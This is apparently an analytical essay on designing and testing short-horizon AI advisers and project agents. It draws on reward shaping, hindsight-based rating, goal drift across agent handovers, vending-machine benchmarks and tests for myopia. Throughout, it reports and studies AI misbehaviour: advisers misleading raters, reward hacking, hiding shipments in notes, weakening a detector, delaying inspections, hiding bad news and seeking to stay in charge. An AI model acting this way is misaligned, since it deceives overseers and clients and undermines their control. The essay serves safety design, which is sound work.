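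The earlier the switch, the higher the implied discount factor. The researchers asked once with an instruction to be "future-oriented" and once with one to be "present-oriented", then subtracted the present-oriented average discount factor from the future-oriented one. The largest possible difference was 0.33 (0.95 − 0.62).

Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to the maximum. Some models moved in the wrong direction. GPT-4o, for example, discounted the future more heavily when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer every time, while the smaller Llama model's answers varied widely. The two successful models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a disaster. None of the twelve models changed its answers based on whether the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United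 States.

A high score on this measure shows that a model follows an instruction about patience, not that it gives good advice. Turning 19 cents into 20 in three weeks is a rate of return that would more than double someone's money in a year. Even a very impatient client with a little cash in hand should wait for the larger sum, because they can spend their own cash now. An adviser that recommended waiting from the second question onwards, whatever the client's temperament, would give sound financial advice and score zero. The sums are also tiny, and all twelve models are well behind today's best.

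The test is more useful for judging advice if the instruction describes a client's needs instead of the model's attitude. For example, a tester could say that the client must pay rent in two weeks and has no other money. Those facts change the right recommendation.

### Do immediate ratings distort advice?

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of answers they have just read. Two papers argue that this training makes chatbots pleasant in the short run but harmful in the long run. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) warns that such ratings miss the gradual loss of skills, relationships and independence. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI companies to offer at least one optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being.

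Neither paper runs an experiment to test the charge. Denton and colleagues review existing research, including a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded while they used AI. That study is evidence of delayed harm from using AI, but it doesn't show that immediate ratings caused the harm, since people can lose a skill by delegating it to an excellent assistant. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training methods are not the only cause of the risks they describe.

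Anderson and colleagues rely on studies closer to the question. Cheng and colleagues found that models endorse users' questionable views of a situation much more often than people do. They later found that flattering models make users more dependent and less inclined to act for others' benefit. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily take personal advice from AI but their well-being doesn't improve. Anderson and colleagues also cite press accounts of users whose delusions grew over days of conversation with a chatbot. This evidence makes the charge plausible, but as they present it, none of it compares models that differ only in when people rated them.

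The charge also depends on what the rater is asked. A rater can give a score within a minute for either "Did you like this answer?" or "How useful will this advice be in thirty years?", but only the second question calls for far-sighted approval. A builder can therefore respond to the charge by changing the question, without lengthening the optimization horizon. The rater must still be able to answer the new question without being misled by the adviser.

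### Showing raters the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison using small Llama models trained to advise shoppers, restaurant customers and students choosing courses. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the adviser can see each product's features. An adviser scored as soon as the conversation ends can do well by claiming that a product has everything the customer wants.

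Their alternative is to show the rater a simulated outcome before the rater scores the adviser. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy. A world model, a program that predicts what happens next, then shows whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. In the main experiments, one large Llama model served as the customer, the rater and the world model.

This design is meant to keep the adviser from influencing the prediction that the score depends on. A rater who has to imagine the outcome relies on beliefs that the adviser has just influenced. The world model can predict the outcome without using the conversation, so a false claim about the television doesn't affect its prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model makes mistakes, because nothing the adviser says can cause those mistakes.

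As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases. Training with simulated hindsight improved both satisfaction and purchases. The researchers then tested the shopping advisers on 200 people, who read answers the models had written in advance. Participants decided whether to buy, rated the adviser, and rated it again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. True utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with less for an unnecessarily expensive one.

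| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor test. People rated the two advisers almost equally, although one of them left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

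This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can teach a model to mislead people, but much weaker evidence that simulated hindsight would improve advice about pensions. The "long term" in the study ends when someone unpacks a television, and the true answer was in a table from the start. A world model for a pension would have to predict decades of wages, markets and illness. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

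### The dispute over hindsight

In their reply to this work, Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't prevent flattery. But they object that scoring advice by its consequences again allows multi-step reward hacking, as it did in their loan experiment when a frozen model made the decisions. For future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to keep scoring advice by the overseer's foresight and to address flattery by other means, such as tools that help people evaluate difficult work.

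The two groups are concerned with different ways of earning an undeserved score. Simulated hindsight makes it harder for the adviser to score well by giving the rater false beliefs. But it leaves the adviser free to influence what the simulated client does, and the client's actions determine the outcome that the rater sees. This is harmless if the outcome includes everything that matters. If a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, for example, the outcome shows whether they got one, and steering them towards one is the adviser's job. In the loan experiment, the outcome left out fairness, and the agent steered the decision in a way its designers had forbidden.

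Retirement advice carries the same risk if raters see only a simulated client's bank balance at 85. An AI adviser could score well by frightening clients out of spending, since the balance wouldn't show the holidays they never took. If house prices always rise in the simulation, it could also score well by recommending property, without deceiving anyone.

Scoring advice by foresight therefore lets some advice win approval by flattering or misleading the overseer, while scoring it in hindsight, by its simulated consequences, lets some win approval through effects that nobody noticed or understood. Hindsight looks like the better choice for a simple purchase with a complete and checkable result. For a century of flood defence, no simulation covers everything a town cares about, so the hidden effects are the greater danger.

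Anderson and colleagues want developers to reward lower regret and progress towards users' goals. This would bring the same danger back, because the reward would depend on real consequences. A builder can get much of the benefit by keeping those consequences out of the adviser's reward and using them to test the adviser and to teach overseers which advice tends to disappoint. Some pressure remains if the builder tries many versions and keeps the one with the best test results, so it helps to hold back some test questions until the final choice.

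### A test protocol

The following test needs a spreadsheet, a few dozen questions and some raters. It covers only the advice, so checking the system's motives requires separate tests.

1. **Write down the right answers first.** For savings, calculate them with a simple life-cycle model. For a research programme or a career, list what a good answer must include before reading any of the system's answers. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) does this for four scenarios. Its comparison with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini found that they often launched into detailed analysis when they should have questioned how the person was making the decision.
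2. **Use real people's questions.** Collect at least 20 from likely users, and write a second version of each with all the relevant facts. If only the second version gets good advice, the system needs to ask for more information.
3. **Move the deadline.** Offer a small early payoff and a large one in ten years, with deadlines of 1, 5, 9, 11 and 30 years. The system should never recommend the late payoff when it would miss the deadline. Swap the order of the options and check that the advice stays the same.
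4. **Change the client.** Ask about spending 110 now or receiving 300 in ten years, for one client who discounts by 0.95 a year and another who discounts by 0.85. The advice should differ. Then change only the client's gender or the system's persona. If the advice changes, the system should be able to give a good reason.
5. **Add a shock.** Have the client lose their job with a year's spending in savings, and in a separate conversation have stocks rise by 20%. Look for advice to use the savings and to rebalance the existing portfolio.
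6. **Rate the advice twice.** Ask raters for a score immediately, then show them several simulated outcomes, including bad luck, and ask again. A large average drop suggests that the advice oversells. Keep the second score out of training.
7. **Repeat and compare.** Ask each question at least ten times in new conversations, since a single good answer may be luck. Give the same questions to another AI model and, if possible, to a human adviser, and hide from the raters which answer came from whom.

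## Carrying out an investment over many steps

Recommending an investment takes one action, but a system that carries one out has to act every time a payment is due. Suppose a town asks an AI system to run a project that costs 10 a year for nine years and pays 200 in year ten. The figures are certain and the town doesn't discount, so the project earns 110 overall. If the system's score is this year's cash, paying scores −10 and stopping scores 0, so the system stops in the first year. It would also stop in year nine, when only one payment remains before the 200.

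### Scoring the change in value

The overseer can prevent this by having an assessor value the project every year and adding the change in value to that year's score. After t payments, 9 − t payments remain, so the project is worth

200 − 10(9 − t) = 110 + 10t

Each payment leaves one fewer to make, which raises the project's value by 10, so paying scores −10 + 10 = 0. Stopping costs no cash but reduces the project's value to zero, so it scores −(110 + 10t).

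| Payments already made | Value of the project | Score for paying | Score for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 0 | −110 |
| 4 | 150 | 0 | −150 |
| 8 | 190 | 0 | −190 |

In year ten the 200 arrives and the project has nothing left to deliver, so the score is 200 − 200, which is again 0. The system makes all nine payments even though its optimization horizon is still one year.

The system will also stop paying if finishing is no longer worthwhile. Suppose that after four payments a new reservoir upstream cuts the payoff from 200 to 40. The five remaining payments would cost 50, so finishing would score 10 less than stopping, and the system stops. If the payoff falls only to 60, finishing is still worth 10 and the system carries on, even though the town will have spent 90 in total to get 60. The 40 already spent doesn't affect the choice because it is gone either way.

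### Potential-based shaping

This way of scoring is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, developed to help ordinary reinforcement learning agents learn faster. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When an action leads from s to a new situation s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

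γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the town's project, the discount factor γ is 1 and the potential is 110 + 10t.

Their theorem guarantees that this bonus never changes which behaviour is best over the whole task. The bonuses cancel because each situation's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the potentials at the start and the end remain, and no action can change the start. In the town's project, making every payment earns 110 without the bonuses and 0 with them, while stopping at once earns 0 without them and −110 with them. The bonuses lower both totals by 110, so the gap between the two plans stays the same.

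Other bonuses can change the best behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a short track. Every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move back solves the problem. Klassen also cites a real case from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

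Without discounting, the potential must be 0 once the project ends, however it ends. If the town's accounts still listed an abandoned building site at its old value, stopping would score 0, the same as paying, and the system would have no reason to prefer finishing.

The theorem applies to agents that add up rewards over the whole task. A system that looks only one step ahead never sees the bonuses cancel, so it needs something stronger, which is for the potential to equal the true value V(s) of each situation under the best possible plan. An action then scores

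R + γV(s′) − V(s)

By definition, V(s) is the highest average of R + γV(s′) that any action can achieve. The best action therefore scores 0 on average, and every other action scores below 0 by the amount it loses in the long run. Choosing the action with the highest average score at each step produces the best long-term plan without looking ahead. Klassen notes that a potential like this would also make learning easy for an ordinary agent.

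An inaccurate potential does much less harm to an ordinary agent than to a one-step system. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential for the agent's initial estimate of future rewards. An ordinary agent can correct that estimate from later rewards, whereas a one-step system repeats the assessor's mistakes until the assessor corrects them.

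### When the assessor is wrong

As with one-off advice, very large errors in the assessor's estimates may not change the decision to keep paying. The current value is subtracted from the score of every action, so it can't affect which action scores highest. Paying scores higher than stopping as long as the assessor expects the project to be worth more than 10 after the next payment. In the first year the correct figure is 120, so the assessor could undervalue the project by more than 90% and the system would still pay.

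Errors that favour one way of spending over another are more harmful. Suppose the assessor overvalues a visible milestone, such as a steel gate that does nothing to hold back water, by 30. If the gate costs an extra 25, a year with it scores 5 and a year without it scores 0, so the system builds it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in robot soccer, where a bonus for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring goals.

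The assessor may notice the mistake a year later and lower the project's value by 30. That is too late to affect the decision to build the gate, and it lowers the score of every action in the later year equally, so it doesn't change what the system does then either. An agent that added up both years would score the gate at 5 − 30 = −25 and leave it out.

The correction can also give the system a reason to delay inspections. If the assessor will discover the mistake only through an inspection, and the system decides when inspections happen, postponing the inspection saves the system 30 points this year. Inspections should therefore take place on dates that the system can't change.

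The shaping formula also uses the situation the project actually reached, so an assessor who values the site at the end of the year makes the reward depend on outcomes again. Farquhar and colleagues rule out that dependence, even though they describe far-sighted approval as a kind of reward shaping. For example, a system that covers a crack before the annual visit would earn credit for a sound wall.

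One way around this is to score each year's plan by the value the assessor predicts before the work begins. The inspection at the end of the year then sets only the starting value for the next year, which is the same whichever action is taken that year. The town still learns about the crack, and the assessor can predict better next time, but covering it up doesn't raise the score. But the score also misses careless work during the year, so the town needs someone else to check the work.

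### Managers who sacrifice investment for current earnings

Company managers have long worked under a similar arrangement, because a share price is an estimate of a company's future value. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that even someone who holds shares briefly can gain from a long-term investment such as a factory modernization, because in a perfect market the price reflects the benefit before the investment pays off.

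Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows how this can fail even if the market makes the best possible use of the information it has. In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and the market sees only the total, so high earnings this year raise its forecast for later years. The manager can secretly add b to this year's earnings at a cost of c(b) next year, for example by spending less on looking after clients. The first unit costs 1 + r next year, where r is the return that shareholders require, and each further unit costs more. A manager who cared only about the company's long-run value would choose b = 0.

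But this manager will sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price. If α is the weight that the market gives to this year's earnings when it forecasts later ones, the manager keeps adding to b until

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

where c′(b) is next year's cost of the last unit added. With r at 10%, π at 0.1 and α at 0.2, that cost is about 1.47. The manager will give up 1.47 next year to show 1 more today, and will reject any unseen investment that returns less than 47%, although shareholders would be content with 10%.

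Investors subtract the amount by which they expect managers to inflate earnings. If a manager stopped inflating them, investors would still subtract that amount and the company would look worse than it is, so managers keep inflating earnings and nobody gains. An assessor who discovers that an AI system inflates its results by 5 a year has the same problem, because subtracting 5 from every score still leaves the inflated plan ahead of the honest one.

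In Stein's model, managers cut only the investments that outsiders can't see. A new factory is safe because it appears in the accounts, while low prices meant to win loyal customers just look like poor earnings. A system managing a flood barrier could likewise keep building walls and cut staff training and maintenance. The assessor should therefore get separate figures for spending with no visible result. The assessor should also give little weight to this year's cash when it is a poor guide to later years. Stein expects less pressure on a young biotechnology company because its current earnings are a poor guide to the value of a product it hasn't developed yet.

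The economist Michael Jensen argued instead that pressure from share prices stops managers from wasting money on projects that benefit only themselves. He also concluded that managers had no reason to hold back on investment, because evidence showed that share prices usually rise when companies announce it. Stein replies that if managers accept only projects with very high returns, news of an accepted project is especially good, so the price would rise even if they were investing far too little. Stein accepts that pressure can also cut real waste, which means that shielding managers from it could protect bad projects. A builder who shields an AI system's project from scrutiny takes the same risk.

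### Committing the money in advance

Stein describes how Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer, invested without pressure over yearly earnings. In 1980 it set up a subsidiary to fund small technology firms, and by the end of 1984 it had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them. Analog's accounts showed each investment at cost and normally left out the firms' yearly profits and losses, so once the money was committed, the firms had no reason to skimp on research to improve Analog's earnings.

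In 1985 a change in accounting rules forced Analog to report the firms' expenses as its own. Analog's new investments in the firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one company, and Stein calls for a broader study.

The town could similarly put all 90 into a separate account at the start, leaving one decision instead of nine. This helps if each decision carries a small risk of error. If the system has an independent 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each payment, a project with nine yearly payments has a 91% chance of reaching the end. Paying monthly would mean 108 decisions and reduce that chance to about 34%. A builder who needs short steps for other reasons can make payments automatic, so that stopping the project takes a separate decision.

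Locking the money in has a cost too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, after four payments, the town learns that the project will never pay anything. If the money is locked in, the town wastes the remaining 50, an average loss of 10. However, a system that is free to stop might stop a sound project by mistake, which would lose 150. If it stops a sound project with probability q, the average loss is 0.8 × q × 150, or 120q. Locking the money in is therefore better if q is above about 8%.

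The town can avoid most of both losses by letting people cancel at fixed review dates, perhaps after the third and sixth payments. Between reviews, the account pays only for the project, and the system can't redirect the money. At each review, an assessor who doesn't report to the system compares the remaining cost with the expected payoff. Frequent reviews suit construction, where an engineer can judge progress, much better than early research. Research may produce little to judge for years, and frequent reviews would give the system more reason to produce something that looks like progress.

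The system should be able to recommend cancelling, but the town should decide, and its decision shouldn't affect the system's score. If the town cancels after four payments, the project's value falls from 150 to 0, and a system scored on that change would lose 150. During that year it would have a reason to argue against cancellation or hide bad news. The overseer can remove this reason by scoring the system's work and recommendation before the town decides.

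### Handing the work from one run to the next

A ten-year project will outlast any single run of a model, and probably the model itself. Carlsmith suggests thinking of a system that optimizes only for the reward for its next step as a succession of separate agents. Each agent depends on the records it receives. Experiments on *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time, show that the choice of records matters.

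In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues asked models to manage a simulated investment fund. The fund's real goal was to reduce emissions, but the model first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps as a means to that end. It then had to notice that it had reached a target, return to the real goal and sell its high-emission stocks. The task resembles a long investment because the early steps make sense only if the model later uses what they produced.

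GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought. But in the longest version, with emails and news urging it to keep pursuing profit, it failed to sell many of its old stocks. At the end, those stocks' share of the portfolio was 72 percentage points higher than in a fund that had pursued low emissions throughout. In general, the agents were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones, much as GPT-5.2 neglected existing holdings in the financial-advice study.

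The researchers then deleted the record of the earlier steps and kept only the instructions and the portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase, which suggests that the agents had been imitating their own past behaviour. Filling the record with a repeated word had much less effect, so the record's length alone doesn't seem to be the main cause. Each setting had only ten runs, and the models are now old.

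Newer models mostly keep to their goal when pressed to abandon it, but they can pick up drift from other models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave several models a profit goal and 30 steps of messages urging them to cut emissions instead. Every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. They then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and showed them its full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

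When the models took over after a long task in which the emissions goal came first and the profit goal last, most of them put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. In separate takeover runs, GPT-5-mini did much better when its instructions explicitly applied the goal to existing holdings as well as new money, but most other models improved little or not at all. A model's tendency to obey its main instructions over conflicting ones in a direct test poorly predicted whether it would resist drift.

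The researchers also changed the goal partway through by editing the original instructions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Inherited records had a different effect in a separate simulation of a hospital emergency room, so a builder should test the handover on the actual task.

These results favour starting each year's run with a short brief instead of a full transcript. For the town's project, the brief should contain the purpose, the payments already made and those still due, the conditions for stopping, and any earlier decisions that the new run has to reverse. If the town changes the purpose, it should write a new brief and start a new run. The full transcript can stay in an archive for people to check.

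A brief that is too short causes the opposite problem. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small real shop and concluded that Claude had probably struggled at first because it lacked the right tools. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claude a system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. It also changed several other things at the same time, so it is unclear how much the records helped.

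Notes can also pass bad practices from one run to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7, while running a simulated business, wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. A later run that received those notes could mistake the policy for the owner's instruction. Notes that let successive runs cooperate towards something nobody requested would defeat the point of the short horizon. The town should therefore write the purpose and the rules itself, and let the system add only a dated log that a person reads before each handover.

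Splitting the work among several agents creates another kind of handover. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the main task. A common case is an agent that checks other agents' work and rejects results that are good enough. On the town's project, such a checker could delay a payment for months by being too thorough. A deadline for each check, after which a person decides, would limit the delay.

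### Evidence from simulated businesses

Business simulations test whether agents spend money now to earn more later. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, pays a $2 daily fee and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Staying on task for that long used to be the main difficulty. The Decoder reports that in the original version of the test, every model had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop. According to Andon Labs, the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline.

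AI systems are less consistent about spending in advance. A large order ties up cash now in return for cheaper stock over the following weeks. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes November results in which Claude Fable 5.2 placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It ended the year in 12th place with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484.

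This doesn't show that Claude Fable 5.2 gave too little weight to the future. It identified the situation as a test and treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap, and a manager who expects traps has good reason to keep orders small. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. Even the leading model has plenty of room to improve. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

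The scoring also limits what the test can show about long-term investment. Agents are scored only on their bank balance at the end of the year and are told that unrealized profits don't count. In the last week, an agent therefore has no reason to buy stock that will sell the next year or to keep a supplier's goodwill. The test covers investments that pay off before the final score, while the town's system must make payments that bring a return years after it is scored.

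A later test shows what can happen when businesses are scored too early. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and that all 15 had lost money when the test ended after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although it made no sales. One of its businesses, Exhibit Volume, lost $18, while Santa Picked Up, run by a Claude model, made four sales and lost $177.

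Santa Picked Up may have wasted its money, or it may have spent it on attracting customers who would have returned. Its balance after 77 hours doesn't show which, and judging by that balance favours a business that does almost nothing. Adding an estimate of the business's value to the balance could correct this, but only if the assessor could tell a promising young business from a failing one.

A builder could get closer to the town's problem by splitting the vending-machine year into four runs. Each run's score would be its cash flow plus the change in an outside valuation of the stock and supplier contracts. The next run would receive only a written brief. The builder could then compare the final balance with that of an agent that ran the business for the whole year. A third test, with four runs that use the same briefs but work towards the year-end balance, would separate the effect of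 the scoring from the effect of the handovers.

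## Testing whether the system has stayed short-sighted

An AI system that makes all nine payments on a town's flood barrier on time may be optimizing only for each year's score. It may instead have come to optimize for finishing the barrier, or for staying in charge of it as long as possible. All three goals lead to the same payments, so the town can't tell from a good record which one the system has. The town needs to test the system with choices where the goals lead to different actions, especially ones where the system would gain later by serving the town badly now.

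### Choices that separate the motives

Suppose System B, the adviser whose overseer discounts the client's outcomes by 0.97 a year, must recommend one of two plans. The first pays the client 300 in ten years and needs no further advice. The second pays 280 in ten years and keeps the system on as manager until then. The overseer scores the plans at about 221 and 206. A system that optimizes only today's score recommends the first plan, but one that also optimizes its own later scores may recommend the second, giving up 15 points today in exchange for ten more years of scores.

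This choice doesn't expose a system that has adopted the client's wealth as a long-term goal, because that system would also choose the 300. To expose it, the tester needs a case where the overseer is mistaken. In an earlier example, the overseer expected a rival scheme to pay 400 when it would really pay 250, and scored it at 295. Given the correct figure, a system that optimizes for today's score recommends the rival, while one that optimizes for the client's wealth in year ten recommends the better plan, even though that plan scores 74 points lower.

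| What the system wants | 300 for the client, or 280 and a job for the system | A true 300, or a 250 that the overseer takes for 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's score | The 300 | The overrated scheme |
| Its own scores for ten years | The 280 and the job | Probably the overrated scheme, to stay in favour |
| The client's wealth in year ten | The 300 | The true 300 |

With the overrated scheme, the short-sighted answer is also the bad one, so a builder who rewards good answers in that case is training away the short-sightedness that the test was meant to confirm. A good answer does not prove that the system has a long-term goal, because a system that habitually states its honest opinion would give the same answer.

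### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the problem with a single button. Pressing it gives the agent a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, while not pressing it gives zero in both. An agent with a discount factor of γ per episode values pressing at 1 − 10γ, so it presses if γ is below 0.1 and doesn't if γ is higher. Xu and Hubinger want agents that press reliably, because an agent that gives up reward now for more reward later might also behave well throughout training in order to get what it wants afterwards.

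Some training methods already contain something like this button. In "confessions" training, a model completes a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for an honest account of what it did. If it used a trick to score well on the task, admitting this earns reward now, but the developers may then close the loophole, which would reduce reward in later episodes. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) predicts that a model which cares about later episodes may keep quiet and accept the lower score. A model that cares only about the current episode has no such reason to keep quiet, because being taken out of service would not reduce the reward it cares about.

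### Why a short-horizon agent might refrain

An agent can refrain from pressing without caring about the next episode. The −10 from each press falls on the agent's successor, so any agent may start its episode with a −10 from its predecessor. If agents in successive episodes reason alike, an agent that presses has evidence that its predecessor pressed too. When every agent presses, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and when every agent refrains, each gets 0. An agent that compares these totals refrains because it expects to be 9 better off. Xu and Hubinger call this reasoning *superrationality*.

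Refraining can look better even if the agents are not perfect copies. Let Δ be the probability that the predecessor pressed given that this agent presses, minus the probability that it pressed given that this agent refrains. Refraining looks better whenever 10Δ is greater than 1, so a difference of just over 10 percentage points is enough.

The predecessor has already acted, though, and nothing the agent does now can change that, so an agent that counts only what its own action causes will press. Xu and Hubinger suggest building agents that stick to this kind of reasoning, using what they jokingly call a "dumb decision theory". Causal decision theory, the standard theory that counts only an action's effects, meets most of their requirements, but an agent using it may do better by rewriting itself to use another theory. A comment beneath the post argues that common training methods already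 make reward-seeking agents more likely to refuse such bargains, because these methods reinforce individual actions. Selecting among whole agents could have the opposite effect.

Uncertainty about time gives an agent another reason to refrain, even if it cares only about the step it is on. In Xu and Hubinger's variant, every agent acting after step 1,000 receives the −10. An agent that gives probability p to being one of them expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refrains if p is above 10%. Suppose it knows only how long the run is and considers every step equally likely. In a run of 1,100 steps, p is about 9.1%, so it presses. In a run of 1,112 steps or more, p is above 10%, so it refrains.

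Confusion over whose reward is whose has a similar effect. Suppose two agents each gain 1 by cooperating, while one that betrays a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the cooperator with −1. If there is a 50% chance that their actions will be swapped, betraying a cooperator is worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average, so a selfish agent does better by cooperating and getting 1. Xu and Hubinger also describe an agent that can either take +1 and end everything or lose 1 to give its predecessor 10. It might choose the second option because it suspects that the predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist.

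These cases make a single refusal to press hard to interpret, but a tester can remove the innocent explanations in turn:

- Tell the agent which step it is on and that no earlier episode had a button. It then has no predecessor's press to worry about and no doubt about its position. If it believes this and still refrains, concern for the next episode becomes a more likely explanation.
- Let the −10 fall on an unrelated system. An agent that refrains here too may simply dislike imposing costs on others, which is no sign of long-term aims for itself.
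- Vary the later cost from 2 to 1,000 while the immediate reward stays at 1. An agent with a discount factor should switch at a particular cost, and the switching point gives a rough estimate of the factor.

### Short sight is not safety

An agent can press the button every time and still be dangerous. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-sighted goal. An agent whose only goal at each step is not to press the button would fail the test despite being perfectly short-sighted. Another agent might want only to do well by the standards of the training process at each step. It would look excellent during training, but its behaviour afterwards would be unpredictable.

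Xu and Hubinger don't expect such contrived goals to matter much in practice, partly because "do well in training" seems more complicated than most goals a developer would train for. They wrote this in 2021, and the later measurements of reward-seeking described below make it look optimistic. Developers need to check a system's goal separately from the length of its horizon, because a pension adviser whose only goal is to sell the most expensive fund today would pass a test for short-sightedness.

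### How long-term aims get in

A cutoff or a low discount factor removes one source of long-term aims, but others remain. One is the way a builder chooses among systems after training them. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of an investment manager on yearly scores, then keeps the version whose projects look best after five years. The company has selected for five-year results, even though it trained every version on a one-year horizon.

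*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in toy experiments that a long horizon can arise with no one intending it and no agent reasoning about it. Each agent in effect played a prisoner's dilemma against its own next self, because the action that earned more reward now always made the next step worse. Training rewarded only the current step, so a short-sighted agent should have taken the immediate gain. When the researchers added an outer loop that copied the more successful agents over the less successful ones, some agents learned to cooperate with their later selves. Some agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method, did so even without the outer loop. The researchers fixed the problem by moving learners between environments, so that they didn't inherit the effects of their own earlier actions.

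A model can also pick up long-term goals by imitation. Language models learn from text by and about people who plan for decades, and a model that answers like a company's founder may reproduce the founder's ambitions along with the business sense. The model may also learn a broad idea of itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* points out that people usually write about an AI model as one individual with one name, and that developers train models to have a stable character. A model that comes to pursue reward might therefore pursue it for every copy of itself, in every episode.

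There is a little evidence that a model can value reward beyond its own run. Researchers had deliberately made a model prone to reward hacking, then asked it to write instructions for a program that would detect reward hacking. The model reasoned about how to weaken the program, although nobody was going to use the program on that episode. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reads this as mild evidence that the model valued reward for future copies as well as for itself, contrary to the view that reward-seekers will care only about their own run. Because the model was built to misbehave, we can infer little from this result about how often ordinary training has the same effect.

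A system may also develop long-term aims if training favours simpler goals. "Make the client's fund grow" is simpler than "make the client's fund grow until this session ends", and both earn the same score within the session, so training may produce the goal with no end date. This concern applies to any cutoff, but it doesn't make a longer cutoff worse than a short one. As Carlsmith notes, five minutes is not obviously a simpler limit than a month.

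### When the task becomes the goal

The remaining route matters most here because it arises from the requested investment itself. A company that wants a model to raise its profits over the next year doesn't have time to run many year-long episodes. It can instead reward the model now for actions that look likely to raise profits, but the model may start optimizing for the profits themselves and not just for the good assessment, as in Carlsmith's earlier example.

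Ordinary short-episode training offers some protection against long-term goals. A model that sacrifices reward within the episode for something later scores worse, and training corrects it. Far-sighted approval weakens this protection because working towards the long-term result earns approval. Carlsmith compares the model to an employee whose supervisor is very good at judging what will help the company in the long run. An employee who cares about the company's future may do as well in performance reviews as one who studies the supervisor, or even better, because all their effort goes into helping the company.

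The overseer's assessments, not the length of the episode, then limit how far ahead the learned goal can reach. An overseer who scores a barrier by its value over a century may teach the system a goal that reaches a century ahead, even if each score arrives within a minute.

The overseer's assessments are also imprecise. In Carlsmith's example, an overseer can see that a model's behaviour will probably make the company successful in three years, but can't see whether it will also do great harm to others, which someone who waited three years would know. For the town, the goals "finish the barrier" and "finish the barrier even if the village downstream floods" could earn identical scores for years. Carlsmith thinks this difficulty in telling long-term goals apart raises the risk of instilling a bad one by accident.

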